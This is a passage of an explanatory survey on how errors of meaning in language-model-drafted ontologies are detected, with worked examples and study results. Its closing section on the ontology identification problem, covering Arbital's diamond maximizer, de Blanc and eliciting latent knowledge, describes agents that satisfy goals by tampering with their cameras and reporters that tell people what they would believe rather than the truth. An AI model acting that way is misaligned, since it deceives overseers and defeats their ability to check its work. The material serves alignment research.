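For logical inconsistencies, the program recorded a rate of zero in both ontologies. Lisena and colleagues define this category to include unsatisfiable classes as well as contradictions. Yet they also report classes that are disjoint from their own parents, at rates of 0.3% and 0.5%. These rates work out at about one class in the first ontology and three in the second. Their example is Data Provider, which is a subclass of Company and also disjoint from it:

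- DataProvider ⊑ Company
- DataProvider ⊑ ¬Company

These axioms make Data Provider unsatisfiable, like StudentJudge in the courthouse example. A reasoner that tested every class would report it, so the rate could not be zero.

Perhaps the program used the reasoner only to check whether each ontology as a whole was consistent. An ontology can pass that test even if it contains a class that can have no members. Or the query that found the disjoint parents may have been faulty. Lisena and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. Until someone reruns the check, the count of zero is poor evidence that the ontologies are coherent.

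The program found much higher rates of what Lisena and colleagues call conflicting hierarchy, where a class sits under an unsuitable parent. It flagged 8.0% of the classes in one ontology (about 29) and 8.7% in the other (about 52). One flagged axiom makes Asset Protection a subclass of Wrongdoing. If the labels have their usual meanings, this is false, because locking a warehouse protects assets and is not wrongdoing. Another makes Harassment a subclass of Challenge, which is harder to judge. A company might reasonably list harassment among the challenges it faces, although "challenge" is then a very loose category.

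Lisena and colleagues leave manual confirmation of these flags to future work and acknowledge that some flags mark acceptable choices. For instance, the program questioned whether Corporate Acquisition and Corporate Takeover were synonyms, although the terms differ within the field. The 8.0% and 8.7% figures are therefore rates of suspected errors, and the true error rates could be lower or higher. A detector that looks for dissimilar or opposed names can easily miss a wrong link between similar ones, such as SNOMED CT's link between toxic encephalopathy and toxic metabolic encephalopathy.

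Some of the disjointness axioms also look wrong. The program flagged 1.9% and 3.3% of classes for this problem, including Market Movement and Stock Price Movement, which the ontology makes disjoint. If a change in a share price is a movement in the market, it should belong to both classes, but the axiom forbids this. The system prompts its language model to declare sibling classes disjoint when they represent fundamentally different things. Such axioms give a reasoner more chances to catch mistakes, but they may also have added errors to this ontology.

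Lisena and colleagues conclude that the pitfalls affect only a small fraction of each ontology, citing average rates of 0.9% and 1.5%. These are harmonic means, which depend mostly on the smallest values. The ordinary averages of the same rates are about 4.3% and 3.6%.

### Comparing machine drafts with human ones

Lisena and colleagues describe the pitfalls they list as rare in ontologies made by people, but they ran their program only on drafts by language models. To show that an error is typical of language models, researchers would have to give people the same task or apply the same test to ontologies made by people.

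In *Knowledge Engineering with Large Language Models*, Tsaneva, Herwanto and colleagues collected 82 axioms that undergraduates wrote in 2024, along with each student's explanation of what the axiom should mean. Expert reviewers judged that 53 axioms matched the explanation, 3 matched only under an unstated assumption, and 26 did not match.

One of the students' typical mistakes was to write ≡ where they needed ⊑. For example, a student might want to state that every famous actor plays a main character. Defining FamousActor as equivalent to an actor who plays a main character implies this, but it also makes every actor in a leading role famous, including the lead in a school play. A reasoner finds no contradiction unless the ontology contains a leading actor who cannot be famous.

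Tsaneva and colleagues then gave the 82 explanations to four language models from 2024 and early 2025 and asked for an axiom for each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 79% correct, compared with 65% for the students. However, the models had an easier task, because they received the surrounding definitions and the type of constraint to use, which the students had to work out themselves, and could retry if their syntax was invalid. The result therefore does not prove that the model was better than the students. Even with this help, the best model failed on about a fifth of the requirements, most of which fit in one sentence.

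Goyal and colleagues argue that a language model rereading its own axioms would miss most of the errors they found, but they did not test this. Tsaneva and colleagues showed DeepSeek V3, a model from December 2024, each student axiom beside its explanation. The model caught 23 of the 26 mismatches and raised 21 false alarms. A model can therefore find some errors of meaning by reading, at least when someone else wrote the axiom and stated its purpose.

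In *Ontology Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), Lippolis and colleagues had language models draft whole ontologies from competency questions. According to Lisena and colleagues, who cite the study, the models matched the performance of novice human modellers, but their drafts had superfluous elements, flat hierarchies, and inconsistent domains and ranges. Lisena and colleagues do not name the models.

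Flat hierarchies also appeared in the NeOn-GPT experiments. The expert-made ontology for environmental microbiology is 27 levels deep, while none of the four drafts went deeper than three, so the drafts lack many distinctions that specialists make. But the models started from a very short description of the subject and the experts had far more material, so a language model given the experts' sources might include those distinctions.

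People make many of the same errors. Students confused subclass (⊑) with equivalence (≡). SNOMED CT's developers mixed up subclass links with other relations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output similarly mixed up being a hazard with having one. The error most likely to be typical of language models is the bulk assignment of properties in GPT-4o's wine ontology, but it comes from a single run, and a person with a script could do the same. All the language models named in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, so the counts do not give error rates for the models of late 2026.

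### Fluent labels and a single author

Machine drafts might also be harder to review because language models write fluent labels and comments. Fathallah and colleagues report that their drafts consistently have more annotations per logical axiom than the expert ontologies. Their figures support this only for wine, where the expert ontology has three annotations. In the other three subjects, the expert ontology has more annotations per logical axiom than any of the four drafts. The drafts' annotations may still be more polished, but none of these studies measured whether a well-written comment makes reviewers more likely to overlook a faulty axiom.

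Good wording can raise an automatic score. Fathallah and colleagues measure what they call semantic alignment by converting each label and comment into a list of numbers and finding the closest match in the expert ontology. Most of their scores fall between 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. They also treat axioms as text, so "Trial subClassOf Judge" and "Judge subClassOf Trial" differ only in word order. A draft with a high score uses language similar to the experts', but its axioms may still be false.

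Machine drafting is more distinctive in that one language model can write everything. In NeOn-GPT, the same model writes everything from the competency questions to the English comments and also makes the repairs. In a large human project such as SNOMED CT, different people write, review and use the definitions, so they have more chances to notice one person's misunderstanding.

When the same model writes both the comment and the axiom for a term, a reviewer can find some errors by comparing them. If the model understands the term but writes the axiom badly, the two will disagree. If it misunderstands the term, as with the legal sense of "party", the comment and axiom may agree but both be wrong, and comparing them would not expose the mistake.

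This second effect is a conjecture. The Siemens study could not have measured it well, because people had written the rules and any departure from them counted as an error. To measure it, experts would have to judge a model's comments and axioms separately and count how often both are wrong in the same way, which none of these studies did.

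## Tests that compare axioms with their intended meaning

To find errors of meaning, people have to compare the axioms with something outside the ontology, such as a known case or a reader's understanding of English. The main methods can be tried on a single flawed definition.

Suppose a language model adds a class called JuvenileTrial to the courthouse ontology. The comment describes it as "a trial with at least one defendant, in which every defendant is a minor", but the axiom is:

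JuvenileTrial ≡ Trial ⊓ ∃hasDefendant.Minor

Under this axiom, a juvenile trial is any trial with at least one defendant who is a minor. Other axioms state that minors and adults are persons and that no adult is a minor. The ontology is consistent and coherent.

The correct definition needs both the ∃ ("some") condition and the ∀ ("only") condition. Replacing ∃ with ∀ is not enough, because "has only minors as defendants" is also true of a trial with no defendants. The table applies each version to a trial whose possible defendants are Leo, who is 15, and Max, who is 40.

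| Defendants | Juvenile trial according to the comment? | "Some" (the draft) | "Only" | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Yes | No |
| Leo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max | No | No | No | No |
| Leo and Max | No | Yes | No | No |

The draft gets only the last case wrong, so a test has to reach that case, directly or indirectly, to expose the error.

### Competency questions

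To test an ontology with a competency question, the tester turns the question into a query, runs it on the ontology and compares the result with the expected answer. *Large Language Models Assisting Ontology Evaluation* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2025) credits Vrandečić and Gangemi with proposing to treat these questions like unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on each part of a program. *Bench4KE* (2025) lists several tools for running these tests, such as OntologyTest, in which users write one query per question.

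The method is good at finding missing vocabulary. "Who built and/or renovated an organ?" requires classes for people and organs and a relation for building or renovating. If the ontology lacks one of these, nobody can write the query. But an ontology with all of them could also contain the axiom that every organ is a person, and the query would still return the right builders.

The question "Which trials are juvenile trials?" is a similarly weak test of the flawed definition. The tester can write the query because the class exists, and the answer will be right unless the stored cases include a trial with both a minor and an adult defendant. "Can a juvenile trial have an adult defendant?" is a better test. The tester uses the reasoner to check whether anything could be both a juvenile trial and a trial with an adult defendant. The expected answer is no, but the draft's axioms allow such a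 trial.

*CQ4OE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links each question to the axioms that an ontology needs to answer it. To answer "Which plants eat animals?", an ontology needs a class of carnivorous plants and two axioms, one stating that they are plants and the other that each of them eats some animal. Li and colleagues kept 110 of 255 questions published with six ontologies and added eight of their own. They dropped questions that were about particular individuals, needed outside knowledge or had no answer in the ontology.

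Nine language models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families drafted 162 ontologies from these questions. On average, 63.0% of the questions had at least one of their required axioms in the draft, but only 2.1% had all of them. The second figure is low partly because a draft mostly gets credit for axioms that match the reference ontology, so a different but correct way of answering the question can count as a failure. Repairs guided by HermiT and OOPS! helped only a little. Repaired drafts contained 24.2% of a question's required axioms on average, compared with 18.3% for drafts written in a single pass.

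The question can also be at fault. *When CQs Go Wrong* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from 19 ontology engineers who had checked ontologies against such questions. In the question "Which resources mention an organ builder?", "resources" probably meant documents or records, but some of the engineers searched the ontology for financial terms, perhaps because similar words can refer to money in several European languages.

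Even clear competency questions may leave most of an ontology untested. Álvez and colleagues point out that people write these questions without looking at how the ontology represents knowledge, so many questions can test the same few axioms, and it is hard to tell how much of the ontology they cover.

### Test individuals with known answers

In this test, the tester describes particular cases and records how the ontology should classify them. A reasoner then classifies the cases, and the tester compares its results with the expected ones. The Siemens chatbot was a test individual of this kind.

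The open-world assumption makes the expected answers harder to work out than they seem, for example when a tester enters three trials and lists their defendants without stating that the lists are complete.

| Recorded defendants | Result with the flawed draft | Result with the correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Leo | Juvenile | Undecided |
| Max | Undecided | Not juvenile |
| Leo and Max | Juvenile | Not juvenile |

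Under the correct definition, the first trial is undecided because it could have an unrecorded adult defendant. A tester who used only this trial and expected "juvenile" would pass the flawed draft and fail the correct definition. If the tester adds the fact that the trial has at most one defendant, it counts as juvenile under both definitions.

The trial of Leo and Max exposes the error whether or not the list is complete. The tester can also add the expected answer to the ontology, as a fact stating that this trial is not a juvenile trial. The reasoner then finds a contradiction in the flawed ontology but not in the one with the correct definition. Test individuals therefore let a reasoner find errors of meaning, but a person has to supply the expected answer.

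A tester can describe a legitimate situation and check whether the ontology remains consistent. If it doesn't, some axioms are too strong. The axioms are too weak if the ontology remains consistent when the tester describes an impossible situation.

However, testing covers only the cases that someone thinks of. JuvenileTrial depends on two yes-or-no conditions, whether there is a minor defendant and whether there is an adult one, so four cases are enough. The 33 attributes in the Siemens questionnaire allow about 8.6 billion combinations. A rule that depends on three of them needs only eight cases, but a tester who chooses those eight has to assume that the axiom ignores the other 30 attributes, and a faulty axiom might depend on some of them.

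### Inspecting generated models

A model finder can also generate the cases. It searches for interpretations of a given size that make every axiom true, and a reviewer checks them for absurd situations. Unlike the previous tests, this one doesn't require the reviewer to think of the problem in advance.

A domain containing one trial and two people, Leo and Max, can be used to test the flawed definition. Leo is the only minor and Max is the only adult. If only the trial can have defendants, there are four models, one for each row of the first table. Two of them contain a juvenile trial. Leo is the only defendant in one, and both Leo and Max are defendants in the other. A reviewer who knows what the class should mean will reject the second.

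The same method would reveal the error in the axiom Trial ⊑ Judge, because every model of the courthouse ontology with that axiom added contains a trial that is also a judge.

The main difficulty is the number of models. The original courthouse vocabulary has four classes, one relation and two names, so it has almost 19 million interpretations on a domain of three things. The axioms rule out many of these, but many of the remaining models are odd for uninteresting reasons. In some, Krissy is not a person because no axiom states that students are persons. A reviewer may have to repair several such gaps before noticing a serious error, or else restrict the model finder to models with a particular feature, such as a juvenile trial.

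Generated models are also better at revealing axioms that are too weak than axioms that are too strong. Reviewers can see an absurd situation that a weak axiom lets onto the list, but they are less likely to notice that a strong axiom has kept a legitimate one off it.

### OntoClean

Guarino and Welty developed OntoClean, a method for checking class hierarchies. *Using Large Language Models for OntoClean-based Ontology Refinement* (Zhao, Vetter and Aryan, 2024) describes the method in two steps. First, someone labels each class according to four "meta-properties", which are properties of classes rather than of their members. Then a person or program checks that each class's labels are compatible with its parent's.

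| Meta-property | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether members come with a way to tell one from another | Persons do; water does not |
| Unity | Whether each member is a whole | A person is a whole; an amount of water is not |
| Rigidity | Whether members must belong to the class for as long as they exist | A person cannot stop being a person; a student can stop being a student |
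| Dependence | Whether members depend on something outside the class | A student depends on a school or teacher |

A class is anti-rigid if every member could leave it and still exist. OntoClean requires every subclass of an anti-rigid class to be anti-rigid too. For example, if Student is labeled anti-rigid, adding the axiom that every person is a student causes a contradiction. A person cannot stop being a person while they exist, so if persons are always students, they cannot stop being students either.

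This rule forbids Trial ⊑ Judge, because Judge is anti-rigid (a judge can retire) and Trial is rigid (a trial remains a trial for as long as it exists). It allows the correct axiom Judge ⊑ Person, which places an anti-rigid class under a rigid one.

The axiom "every judge is a student" would also pass OntoClean, since both classes are anti-rigid and have the same labels for the other three properties. OntoClean misses the flawed definition because it checks only the hierarchy, and all three versions of JuvenileTrial place the class under Trial.

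Developers still use OntoClean. *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), about programs that learn to predict the forces between atoms, describes how its developers checked every class for all four meta-properties. The results influenced which classes they declared disjoint. *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies* applied OntoClean to WordNet and found that its hierarchy confused kinds of a thing with individual examples of it.

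The checks are easy to automate, but Zhao and colleagues note that labelling requires philosophical expertise and that experts can disagree. They therefore tried language models as labellers on two ontologies, one of them a simplified version of the pizza teaching ontology. GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave the wrong label about 4% of the time for identity and rigidity. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 60% to 70% of the time for identity and unity. GPT-4's result is encouraging, but the pizza ontology has long been public, so the model may have seen discussions of it during training. A wrong label can hide an error, as when a model labels Judge as rigid and Trial ⊑ Judge passes.

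### Pitfall scanners

A pitfall scanner such as OOPS! needs only the ontology file, so it is easy to run on every draft. It also finds problems that have little to do with logic, such as missing annotations.

OOPS! cannot detect every pitfall in its catalogue. Some depend on the subject or on what a particular ontology is for, and users have to check for these by hand (Poveda, 2016, *oops catalogue of common pitfalls*). Choi and colleagues give the misuse of ∀ as an example of a pitfall that rules cannot detect reliably. The flawed definition contains the same kind of mistake, confusing "some" with "all". Both ∃ and ∀ are legitimate symbols, so no pattern in the file shows that ∃ alone is wrong for juvenile trials.

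*OOPS! (OntOlogy Pitfall Scanner!)*, a set of slides about the tool, says that pitfalls "are not necessarily errors". The scanner that Lisena and colleagues built for machine-drafted ontologies could flag Trial ⊑ Judge if its measures found the two names incompatible. But none of its 19 checks compares a definition with its comment, so it would also miss the error in JuvenileTrial.

### Translating axioms back into English

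Another test hides the name and comment of the class and asks a reader to work out its meaning from the axiom alone. A program first replaces the name with a code and translates the logical symbols by fixed rules, with ∃ as "at least one" and ∀ as "nothing except". The flawed definition becomes:

"A K7 is any trial that has at least one defendant who is a minor."

The reader describes what a K7 is, and someone compares the answer with the hidden comment. A reader would probably answer "a trial involving a minor", which differs from a trial in which every defendant is a minor. Someone who saw the label first might assume the axiom was right and read the sentence less carefully.

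Tsaneva and colleagues give examples of mistakes that this test could reveal. In one, a student wants to state that each course must have at least three students but attaches the condition to the class Student. Translated back, the axiom means that every student attends at least three courses.

Translating axioms with fixed rules produces clumsy sentences. A language model would write better ones, but it might translate what the names in an axiom suggest instead of what the axiom means. Tsaneva and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that models can translate axioms well. They asked four models to explain faulty axioms, and experts gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations 91.95% of the available points. This task was easier than translating an axiom without hints, because the prompt told the model what type of mistake the axiom contained.

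The test cannot hide every name, because a reader could not interpret a sentence such as "a K7 is any K2 that has K5 to at least one K3". The reader will assume that the words left visible have their usual meanings. If the draft used "minor" elsewhere to mean a minor offence, the reader could not tell from this translation.

### Which tests expose the error

The table compares the results for JuvenileTrial with those for Trial ⊑ Judge, assuming that each ontology contains only one of the two errors.

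| Test | Flawed JuvenileTrial | Trial ⊑ Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency and coherence | Missed | Missed |
| "Which trials are juvenile trials?" | Exposed only if the data include a trial with both a minor and an adult defendant | Missed |
| "Can a juvenile trial have an adult defendant?" | Exposed | Missed |
| Test individuals | Exposed by the trial of Leo and Max | Exposed if the tester records that some trial is not a judge |
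| Generated models | Exposed if the reviewer sees a juvenile trial with an adult defendant | Exposed if the reviewer notices that a trial is a judge |
| OntoClean | Missed | Exposed if the labels are right |
| OOPS! | Missed | Missed |
| Translation into English | Exposed if the reader notices "at least one" | Exposed |

Every test that exposes the error in JuvenileTrial relies on a person or program to supply knowledge of what juvenile trials are supposed to be. OntoClean requires less specialised knowledge, but it can find only errors that break a general rule about classes.

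### Training a model to write the questions

Good competency questions take time to write, and a general question such as "Which trials are juvenile trials?" may not reveal the error. Choi and colleagues trained a language model to write questions that target mismatches between a definition and its axioms. They call their dataset and model VSPO, for Validating Semantic Pitfalls in Ontology.

They began with six ontologies whose axioms they took to be correct. For each class or relation, they collected the axioms about it and had GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, write three questions about each axiom. They then created mismatches on purpose:

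| Type | What they changed | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Missing axiom | They removed one axiom, but GPT-4.1 wrote the English definition from the full set. | 266 |
| Undefined axiom | They kept all the axioms, but GPT-4.1 wrote the definition without seeing one of them. | 265 |
| Misused axiom | They swapped "some" with "only", or "and" with "or", in one axiom. The definition came from the original. | 220 |
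| No mismatch | They changed nothing. | 812 |

The flawed definition of JuvenileTrial is close to the third type. In each mismatched instance, the reference answers were the questions about the changed or omitted axiom. Choi and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,368 of the 1,563 instances and kept the other 195 for testing.

During testing, the model wrote questions based on a definition and a set of axioms. A program scored each question's similarity in meaning to the reference questions, and a score of at least 0.7 counted as a match. Precision is the share of the model's questions that matched a reference question, and recall is the share of reference questions that the model matched.

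| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| VSPO | 75.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the training | 29.8% | 20.5% |

Choi and colleagues report that VSPO had 26% higher precision and 28.2% higher recall than GPT-4.1, where both differences are in percentage points. For misused axioms alone, VSPO had 69.0% precision and 63.2% recall, compared with 44.8% and 34.5% for GPT-4.1.

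The advantage also holds for unfamiliar subjects. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues tested the model on each of the six ontologies in turn, after training it on the other five. Precision ranged from 62.0% to 83.3% and recall from 46.3% to 62.3%.

However, the experiment measured how similar the model's questions were to the reference questions. Nobody ran the questions on the faulty ontologies or counted the errors they exposed. A similarity score may also miss small logical differences. One of VSPO's questions about the altered herbivore definition asks whether a herbivore eats only "what is both a plant or a part of a plant", which could mean "and" or "or".

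The reference questions also contain mistakes. GPT-4.1 wrote one about animals that eat only "things with at least one part being a plant". This reverses the relation in the axiom, which is about things that are part of a plant, so the question's description fits a garden but not a leaf. A model could therefore match this reference question and still ask about the wrong thing.

VSPO was trained on questions that GPT-4.1 wrote with the help of a fixed set of templates, and the test questions came from the same process. Some of its lead over the untrained models could therefore also come from learning the expected style.

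The definitions were also unusually helpful because GPT-4.1 wrote them from the axioms, so they were likely to match the axioms closely except where changes were made deliberately. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that most real annotations are sparse or ambiguous. A typical comment on JuvenileTrial might be "a trial involving juveniles", which leaves unclear whether every defendant must be a minor.

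VSPO also generates questions when nothing is wrong, since more than half of its training instances had no mismatch. A question is therefore not evidence of an error. Someone still has to decide the right answer and check it against the axioms.

### When one model writes everything

The comment on JuvenileTrial was correct, so a reviewer could find the error by comparing the comment with the axiom. If the language model had misunderstood the term, it could have written the same axiom with the comment "a trial in which at least one defendant is a minor". If it had also written the tests, the expected answer would have been "juvenile" for Leo and Max, and yes for "Can a juvenile trial have an adult defendant?"

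The draft now passes every test that exposed the error before. The axiom, its comment, the expected answers and a blind translation of the axiom all agree. A model finder could still produce the trial of Leo and Max, but if the same language model reviewed the results, it would not flag the trial as an error.

Tests written by the model that drafted the ontology can reveal slips, but not a misunderstanding that the axioms, labels and tests all share. Competency questions are especially prone to this problem in systems such as NeOn-GPT, where the model drafts the ontology from questions it wrote itself.

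Having a second author write the tests helps to the extent that the two authors make different mistakes. Suppose a drafter misunderstands 5 terms in every 100. Tests by the same drafter will reveal none of these misunderstandings. If a separate tester also misunderstands 5 in 100, and the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, both will misunderstand the same term once in 400 terms on average. But some terms are harder than others, and two people who learned a subject from the same textbook may misunderstand the same ones, as may two language models that learned from similar text. The real figure is then between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20.

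Human reviewers can also lose their independence by seeing a model's answer first. In the 2025 study by Lippolis and colleagues, the 19 engineers judged whether ontologies could answer competency questions, with suggestions from the language model o1-preview for half of the tasks. Correct suggestions raised accuracy from 70.46% to 83.18%, while incorrect ones lowered it from 71.93% to 43.86%, which is worse than guessing. The tasks were mostly about whether an ontology covered a question, and only five participants counted as experts, so the effect could differ for specialists checking definitions in their own field. Still, the result is a good reason to have reviewers record their own answers before seeing the model's.

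### How far outside evidence helps

Separate authors, expert test cases and real data can each avoid this circularity because they reflect how the words are used independently of the drafter. For example, a court clerk who knows that the trial of Leo and Max belongs in an ordinary court would record it as not juvenile, and the reasoner would report that this record contradicts the draft.

The outside author has to know the subject. Lippolis and colleagues observed that reviewers without subject knowledge could judge an ontology's structure but not whether its content was right. Experts also need to know what the axiom is for. Tsaneva and colleagues had pairs of experts compare student axioms with the students' stated intentions. The experts' agreement was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and a third expert settled the disagreements. Nejah,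 Harzallah and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in *What Do Current Evaluation Practices Evaluate About LLMs in Ontology-Oriented Generation?* They recommend expert validation as a safeguard but warn that its results are hard to reproduce if the reviewers don't state their criteria.

Existing resources can replace some of this work, as WordNet did in the tests of SUMO. They are independent of the language model that drafted the ontology, but someone has to map their vocabulary to the ontology's, and many of the apparent problems in the SUMO tests came from that mapping. If the same model also writes the mapping, it can repeat the same misunderstanding there.

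Real records include cases nobody thought to test. A year of court records may contain several trials with both minors and adults among the defendants, along with the court's decision about how to treat each one. But rare cases may still be missing, and the court may use "juvenile" in a different sense from the ontology's users. The records also have to predate the ontology or come from people who don't rely on it. If clerks choose the category by reading the draft's comment, they will record every joint trial of a minor and an adult as juvenile, and comparing the ontology with the data won't reveal the mistake.

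## The ontology identification problem

The ontology identification problem is how to make a goal refer to the right things in the world when an AI system represents them in a different vocabulary from the one used to state the goal, or in a vocabulary that changes. A court clerk can correct a faulty definition of juvenile trials because the clerk and the ontology both use the categories of trials, defendants and minors. An AI system that learns its own model of the world may not represent these things, or may stop representing them as it learns more.

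Writers on this problem often use "ontology" loosely to mean the states and objects in a system's world model, with or without logical axioms. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

### The diamond maximizer

The standard example comes from Arbital's article *Ontology identification problem*, which was online by early 2016. The task is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (joined by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. To set other difficulties aside, the example gives the program unlimited computing power and no rivals. Diamond is much easier to define than happiness or justice. If programmers can't make even this goal refer to the right things in the world, they probably can't do so for more complicated goals.

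The article separates two difficulties:

- **Unknown substrate.** Programmers may not know what the world is ultimately made of. They can define a carbon atom by the six protons in its nucleus, and a proton by its quarks, but there may be something beneath quarks.
- **Unknown representation.** Programmers who know exactly what diamonds are may still not know how to find them in the agent's world model.

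AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, illustrates the second difficulty. It considers every computer program that could predict its sensor inputs from its actions, and gives more weight to programs that have predicted well. One of these programs might model the world accurately down to the atom. But people know only what the program's outputs mean, such as predictions of what a webcam will record, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in its intermediate calculations. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would not help, because it could put pictures in front of its webcam.

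### An agent limited to classical atoms

Arbital next describes an agent whose representation the programmers understand completely. They know about atoms but not nuclei or quantum mechanics, so they let the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms. The agent stores each atom as a number for its element, such as 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is to maximize the count of 6s whose list contains exactly four 6s.

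If hydrogen is 1 and carbon is 6, the carbon atom in methane is 6: (1, 1, 1, 1), because it is bonded to four hydrogen atoms, and it adds nothing to the count. A carbon atom deep inside a diamond is 6: (6, 6, 6, 6) and adds one. The agent can run this count on any future it considers, so the programmers seem to have solved the problem.

Then the agent observes the results of quantum experiments, which none of its hypotheses describe directly. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. Under this hypothesis, carbon atoms exist only in the universe that contains the computer. The agent therefore tries to maximize diamond there, and it is unclear what it would do in our universe.

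The agent's world model is consistent, and its hypothesis fits every observation. As in Putnam's argument, a theory can fit all the evidence under an interpretation in which its words refer to the wrong things.

A formula shows why the agent ignores the quantum world. It chooses the action a with the highest expected amount of diamond:

EU(a) = Σₕ P(h) × D(h, a)

Here h is a hypothesis about the universe, P(h) is its probability, and D(h, a) is the amount of diamond the agent expects if h is true and it takes action a. Suppose the programmers let the agent consider quantum universes too, but the counting rule scores each of them zero because it finds no 6s in them. These universes then add nothing to the total for any action, so they never affect which action is best. An agent that is indifferent to what happens in quantum universes therefore makes the same choices as one that gives them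 a probability of zero.

Once the agent discovers nuclei, the natural repair is to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody had a formula for doing it automatically. The new definition may also settle questions that the old one left open. For example, carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon-12, but two more neutrons. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have decided whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count.

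The same problem can arise without any new physics. An agent might find it more efficient to store a crystal as a single entry instead of listing its atoms. The entry would then contain no 6s for the rule to count, although the diamond had not changed. According to Arbital, changes like this are likely to come well before an AI system overturns physics.

### De Blanc's corridor

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had already described the problem of changing world models and proposed a way to translate goals from one model to another. An agent faces an "ontological crisis" when it replaces its world model and its goal is not well defined in the new one.

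De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to its next state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. The agent's goal is a function U that gives each state of the old model, O₀, a value. De Blanc constructs a map φ from the states of the new model, O₁, to the states of O₀, and gives each state of O₁ the value of the O₀ state it corresponds to. If φ divides a state of O₁ between several states of O₀, that state gets the weighted average of their values.

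To find φ, a program also looks for a map ψ in the other direction and tries to make both models give the same predictions. In the table, Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and A contains the probabilities of each sensor reading.

| Aim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Each model predicts the other's movements | T₁ˣ ≈ ψT₀ˣφ and T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣψ for every action x |
| Each model predicts the other's sensor readings | A₁ ≈ A₀φ and A₀ ≈ A₁ψ |

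Read from right to left, the expression ψT₀ˣφ translates a new state into the old model, applies action x there, and translates the result back. The program searches for the two maps, φ and ψ, that minimize the total mismatch.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The second and third columns below give the best result from ten runs of the search. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing on the third square of the old corridor.

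| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The map gives the obvious answer for the original goal. The other goal, reaching the third square, is harder because that square was both third from the left and second from the right in the old corridor. The map sends the agent to square 4, which is correct if the programmer chose the third square because it was one step from the right end. If the programmer chose it because it was two steps from the left end, the agent should go to square 3. Nothing in the two world models shows which reason the programmer had.

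De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. A reasoner's results don't depend on names either. The method constrains the map by assuming that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. The right end of the new corridor has to correspond to the right end of the old one because both produce the same sensor reading.

This reliance on sensors is also a weakness, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) point out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose the agent's new model includes the possibility that somebody has covered its camera with a screen. The screen shows the right end of the corridor and changes realistically whenever the agent tries to move. The old state "at the right end" predicts every reading, so the best map matches the covered camera with that state. The fake then counts as a success under the translated goal.

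De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and does not present it as a general solution. It also requires too much computation for large models.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues restate the problem for systems that learn their world models from data. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that protects a diamond. A learned predictor uses video from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people.

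Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a second program, the reporter, which reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation into human concepts. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. A "human simulator" takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

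| Case | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| Later: a thief takes it and leaves a picture for the camera | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so the translator cannot score higher than the simulator. If the people who label the cases make mistakes, the simulator scores higher, because it reproduces them.

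Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works however the predictor represents the world, and they reject each proposal once they find a case that defeats it. In one proposal, a person secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the case truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get this case wrong, but one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could devise would get it right. The second reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody understands.

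Another proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. The simulator has to contain an entire human model of the world, while the translator needs only the correspondences between that model and the predictor's. However, the human model has a fixed size, and the correspondences may become more complicated as the predictor grows. With a large enough predictor, the simulator could be simpler than the translator.

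These counterexamples prove only that the methods can fail. Christiano and colleagues think some of the methods might work in practice. They would train many different reporters and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering.

They use "ontology identification" for the case in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model and the main task is to match the parts of that model to the parts of a human model. This is Arbital's unknown representation. They consider new physics a useful illustration but worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which the system's internal representations are neither more detailed nor more general than human concepts and may not resemble concepts at all.

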